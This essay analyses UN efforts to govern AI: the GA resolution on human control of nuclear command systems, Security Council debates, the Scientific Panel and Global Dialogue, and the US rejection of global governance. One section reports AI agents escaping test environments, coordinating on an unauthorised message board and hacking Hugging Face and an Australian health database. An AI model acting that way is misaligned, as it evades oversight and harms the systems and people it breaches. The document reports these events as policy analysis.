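The General Assembly first took up AI and nuclear weapons in autumn 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the draft, according to the UN General Assembly's catalogue entry, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". By including that phrase, the Assembly accepted that integration would happen, so even the states without nuclear weapons did not back Guterres's call to avoid it entirely. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use, and it encourages research on AI that could help verify disarmament.

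The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

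The United States, Britain and France probably voted as they did because they disliked being told to publish doctrine on their most secret systems, in a text that also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. They can hardly have objected to human control itself, since the resolution quotes their own promises of it with approval. The resolution also demands human control over whole command systems, whereas the United States and China had promised it only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It quotes no comparable promise from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though it urges other states to make one. The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

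Treaties offer little help at the moment. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and in May the five-yearly conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House observes that governments find it fairly easy to reject the idea of a machine that launches missiles, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Perry World House is still fairly hopeful about agreements on AI, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for rules made now to matter.

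In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), an American and a Chinese expert proposed building on the Biden–Xi affirmation. One danger that concerns them lies outside the six steps. As The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes it, one side's AI system might interfere with the other's nuclear command network, leaving leaders only minutes to judge what the rival government had intended. Human control over the launch decision would not prevent such an accident from starting.

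President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The agreement he described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control". The president in the example above, who has six minutes to choose from a machine's list of options, would meet it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

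## International rules for AI and the role of the Security Council

In December 2024 Guterres told the Council that every moment of delay in establishing "international guardrails" increased the risk for everyone. He didn't define the guardrails, and the two bodies he asked for in the next sentence, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, cannot make rules. He was clearer at a press conference in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted guardrails that make AI safe, transparent and accountable, and a shared understanding of when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards. He added that isolated pauses in development would not solve the problem, because nobody could verify them and not everyone would join. So by guardrails he means common rules and some way to check that states and companies keep them.

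### From an agency to a panel

Guterres had hoped for something stronger in July 2023, at the Council's first formal meeting on AI. He welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to account for nuclear material; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards that governments write into their own law; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only assesses research. He wanted the new entity to "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance, which is much closer to inspecting nuclear material than to assessing climate research.

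In the same speech he said this would be difficult because the public already had powerful models, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world leaving very little trace. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Inspectors could more easily find the data centres where companies train the most advanced models, since these need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, but they could not learn what a model can do by counting chips.

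Guterres appointed an advisory body to work out the options. As Security Council Report explains, the body's final report in September 2024 did not recommend an agency for the time being. Its members thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. The report proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a global AI fund and a network to build skills in poorer countries. In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue but asked only for ideas on financing.

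The advisory body was probably realistic, because the compact needed very broad support and a reluctant government gives up little by agreeing to a study group and an annual meeting. But states have never agreed on how to tell when the risks justify a real agency.

The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. The Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and the Assembly asked them for an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. They can tell governments that a safeguard doesn't work, but they cannot enter a laboratory, demand its records or order a company to fix the safeguard. The Dialogue lets governments compare their rules and hear from companies and researchers, but it cannot make binding rules.

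The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so they cannot consider autonomous weapons or AI targeting, the most urgent dangers in Guterres's speech.

### "Haves and have-nots"

Guterres said that a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would be perpetually unstable but did not explain why. Other speakers that day gave partial explanations. Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, said the gap threatened the sovereignty and security of developing countries. Sierra Leone's delegate, Michael Imran Kanu, said that much of Africa was increasingly vulnerable to AI-enabled disinformation, which could destabilise fragile societies. Li attributed the gap to the demands of training AI, which needs so much computing power and data that a few very large corporations and select nations do much of the development.

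"Perpetual" is too strong. Countries have long had very unequal access to satellites and nuclear power, and a government doesn't become aggressive because it lacks AI. More plausibly, countries without expertise cannot protect themselves from other people's AI. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A small country would struggle to enforce either demand alone. It also needs people who can tell when something has gone wrong, so a lack of expertise becomes a security problem.

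### Whose rules?

Blinken told the Council that it should use its collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", but he did not explain how it would enforce them. The norms he described already existed, and the United States had helped to create them. They included promises by American companies to develop watermarks for AI content, a code of conduct from the Group of Seven, a new network of AI safety institutes that was devising shared tests, and a treaty on AI and human rights with eleven signatories. Small groups had written all of these, and most were voluntary.

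China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to rules of that kind. He said a handful of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and he wanted the UN to be the "main channel". He also attacked "small enclaves with high walls", presumably a reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. His principle appeals to the many states that have no say in the Group of Seven. It also suits China, which can expect more support in a body where every developing country has a vote.

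Nebenzia accused the United States of exempting itself from rules it imposed on others. One of his examples was the World Trade Organization, which he said Washington had helped to found and was now blocking. That example is fair, since the United States has refused for years to let the organisation fill its appeals body. But Russia's own support for common rules was weak. That autumn it had been the only Council member to vote against the committee draft on military AI. Security Council Report notes that Russia argued the text could fragment the talks in Geneva.

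Algeria's Bendjama asked for more than any of the three powers did. He wanted a binding framework against unlawful military uses of AI, "not tomorrow, not next year, but now". As proof that states could still agree on treaties, he cited the UN convention against cybercrime, which a committee chaired by Algeria had completed that year. The convention is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it targets criminals and did not require governments to give up any weapons of their own.

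The two scientists were more interested in building AI than in restricting it. LeCun proposed that countries collect cultural material in all languages, place supercomputers in several regions and jointly train a free foundation model, a general system that others can adapt to their own purposes. He also asked for rules that do not hinder open-source models. A free model would help countries without advanced AI a lot, because a ministry could adapt it without depending on a foreign company. It would also make guardrails harder to maintain, because developers cannot recall a published model and users can remove its safeguards.

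Li's multilateral institute would be a network of research hubs that also sets norms for developing and deploying AI, "rooted in democratic values". A shared institute could give poorer countries access to computers they cannot afford and produce safety research that belongs to no single company. But the reference to democratic values might keep China out, and Fu would see an institute without China as another small club.

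### The Council as a forum

The Council's main advantage is its power to bind every UN member. It used that power to make general law in 2004, when it adopted resolution 1540, which required all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could do something similar for AI systems that help such groups build weapons. France argued in September 2026 that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Switzerland's delegate noted in 2024 that countries at the forefront of AI sit on the Council, and said this gave them a special responsibility.

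Nebenzia called the Council the wrong place to discuss AI because AI is a global issue, but the Council regularly deals with terrorism, which is also global. He correctly noted that the Summit of the Future had given the Council no part in the new UN arrangements for AI.

A better objection is that a permanent member could use its veto to protect its own companies or armed forces, so whatever the Council did adopt would mostly restrict others. Nebenzia accused the United States of wanting this, and Russia has the same privilege because it also has a veto. Most UN members would also have no vote on rules they had to obey. Some states made that complaint about resolution 1540, and it would be much stronger for a technology that hospitals, schools and banks use every day.

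The Council is suited to dealing with specific threats to peace, such as an armed group that uses AI to make a pathogen. It could also use AI in its own work, and France suggested using it to monitor sanctions. General safety rules need a forum that includes all states. Slovenia's delegate took roughly this view when she called the Council's role "complementary" to the General Assembly's.

The Council has moved slowly. In October 2024 it promised in a formal statement to take scientific advances into account more systematically. The Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

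### The new bodies at work

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had briefed the Council a few months earlier, became a co-chair of the Panel. In July the Panel presented a preliminary report. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), the Panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do.

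The Panel's September brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, was more specific. It described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the brief appeared just as the Assembly's new session opened. It came out two months after the incident, which is quick for a UN body, and gave governments without their own AI experts an account from people who do not work for OpenAI.

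A third publication, in November, dealt with the gap between countries. The Panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommended that countries test systems in their own languages. This advice is useful and makes Guterres's remarks about have-nots somewhat more concrete, but poor countries still need to find the money and staff to follow it.

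The Dialogue began with a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. Axios (2025) called the meeting the first Dialogue, but CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as a launch, with annual meetings to start in Geneva the next year. At the Geneva session on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres set out four priorities (safety, human rights, capacity and transparency) and said he hoped broad participation would lead to concrete action.

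He later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because every UN member could take part when the General Assembly adopted its AI resolutions in 2024. He may have meant discussions outside the UN. His advisory body had counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives, most of them run by richer states. On that reading, the Dialogue has achieved part of its purpose, which is bringing more countries into the discussion.

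### The American reversal

The Council returned to AI on 24 September 2025, with South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, in the chair. Guterres again asked for human control over the use of force and for help for poorer countries. He also asked for coherent regulation and protection against false information in conflicts. Bengio told the Council that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. He said any agreement would need technical means of verification, in software and in chips, because rival countries do not trust each other. Yejin Choi of Stanford University asked for smaller models that more countries could afford to build. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

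The American delegate, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, noted how different this sounded from the earlier American position. Nine months before, Blinken had wanted the Council to enforce norms.

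American officials have kept to the new line since. Kratsios repeated it at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (AFP, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department offered "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning partnerships among free-market economies that leave companies room to build and invest (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, about twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). Trump called such oversight a "globalist scheme" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026).

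The American case has some force. UN negotiations are slow, AI changes within months, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how easily one or two governments can remove the substance from a text. But the case is hard to apply to the OpenAI agents. On 23 September 2026, the day the Council met to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Partnerships that promote investment do not establish whom Australia should contact about such an incident, or what an American company owes it.

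France's foreign minister chaired that meeting, where Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Kratsios responded to such concerns by saying that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while China called for countries to govern AI together.

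Despite their different rhetoric, Blinken and Kratsios both preferred voluntary commitments and groups of like-minded states, and neither proposed that the UN should be able to inspect an American company. Unlike Kratsios, Blinken accepted the UN as a place where norms might become stronger over time. Nebenzia's accusation that the United States would write global rules and exempt itself no longer fits, because the United States now opposes such rules for everyone. It still makes arrangements with China, its main rival, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents.

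### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mottley hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic requirements for transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other.

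Reports differ on how much he asked for. Xinhua reported that he asked states to develop the framework within a year. The UN's news story, which allAfrica carried, quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions" and mentions no deadline. A year is enough time to start talks but very little time to finish them, as his 2026 date for autonomous weapons had just shown. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press for either version.

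The next day he took the same ideas to the Security Council, which was debating how to resolve conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. He said that governments must use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. According to Xinhua, he also said that companies must be held accountable, arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug, but nobody at the UN has such power over an AI model. His 2023 idea included that power, but the Panel and the Dialogue, which are lighter bodies, do not have it.

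A vote in the same week suggests that adding more will be hard. The United States and the European Union objected to a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, but a committee of the General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia wrote the draft, according to the Russian state media report *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (Sputnik, 2026), so some of the votes against it may have been more about Russia than about the UN. Still, the split is a change from 2024, when the Assembly adopted both of its resolutions on civilian AI by consensus. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December.
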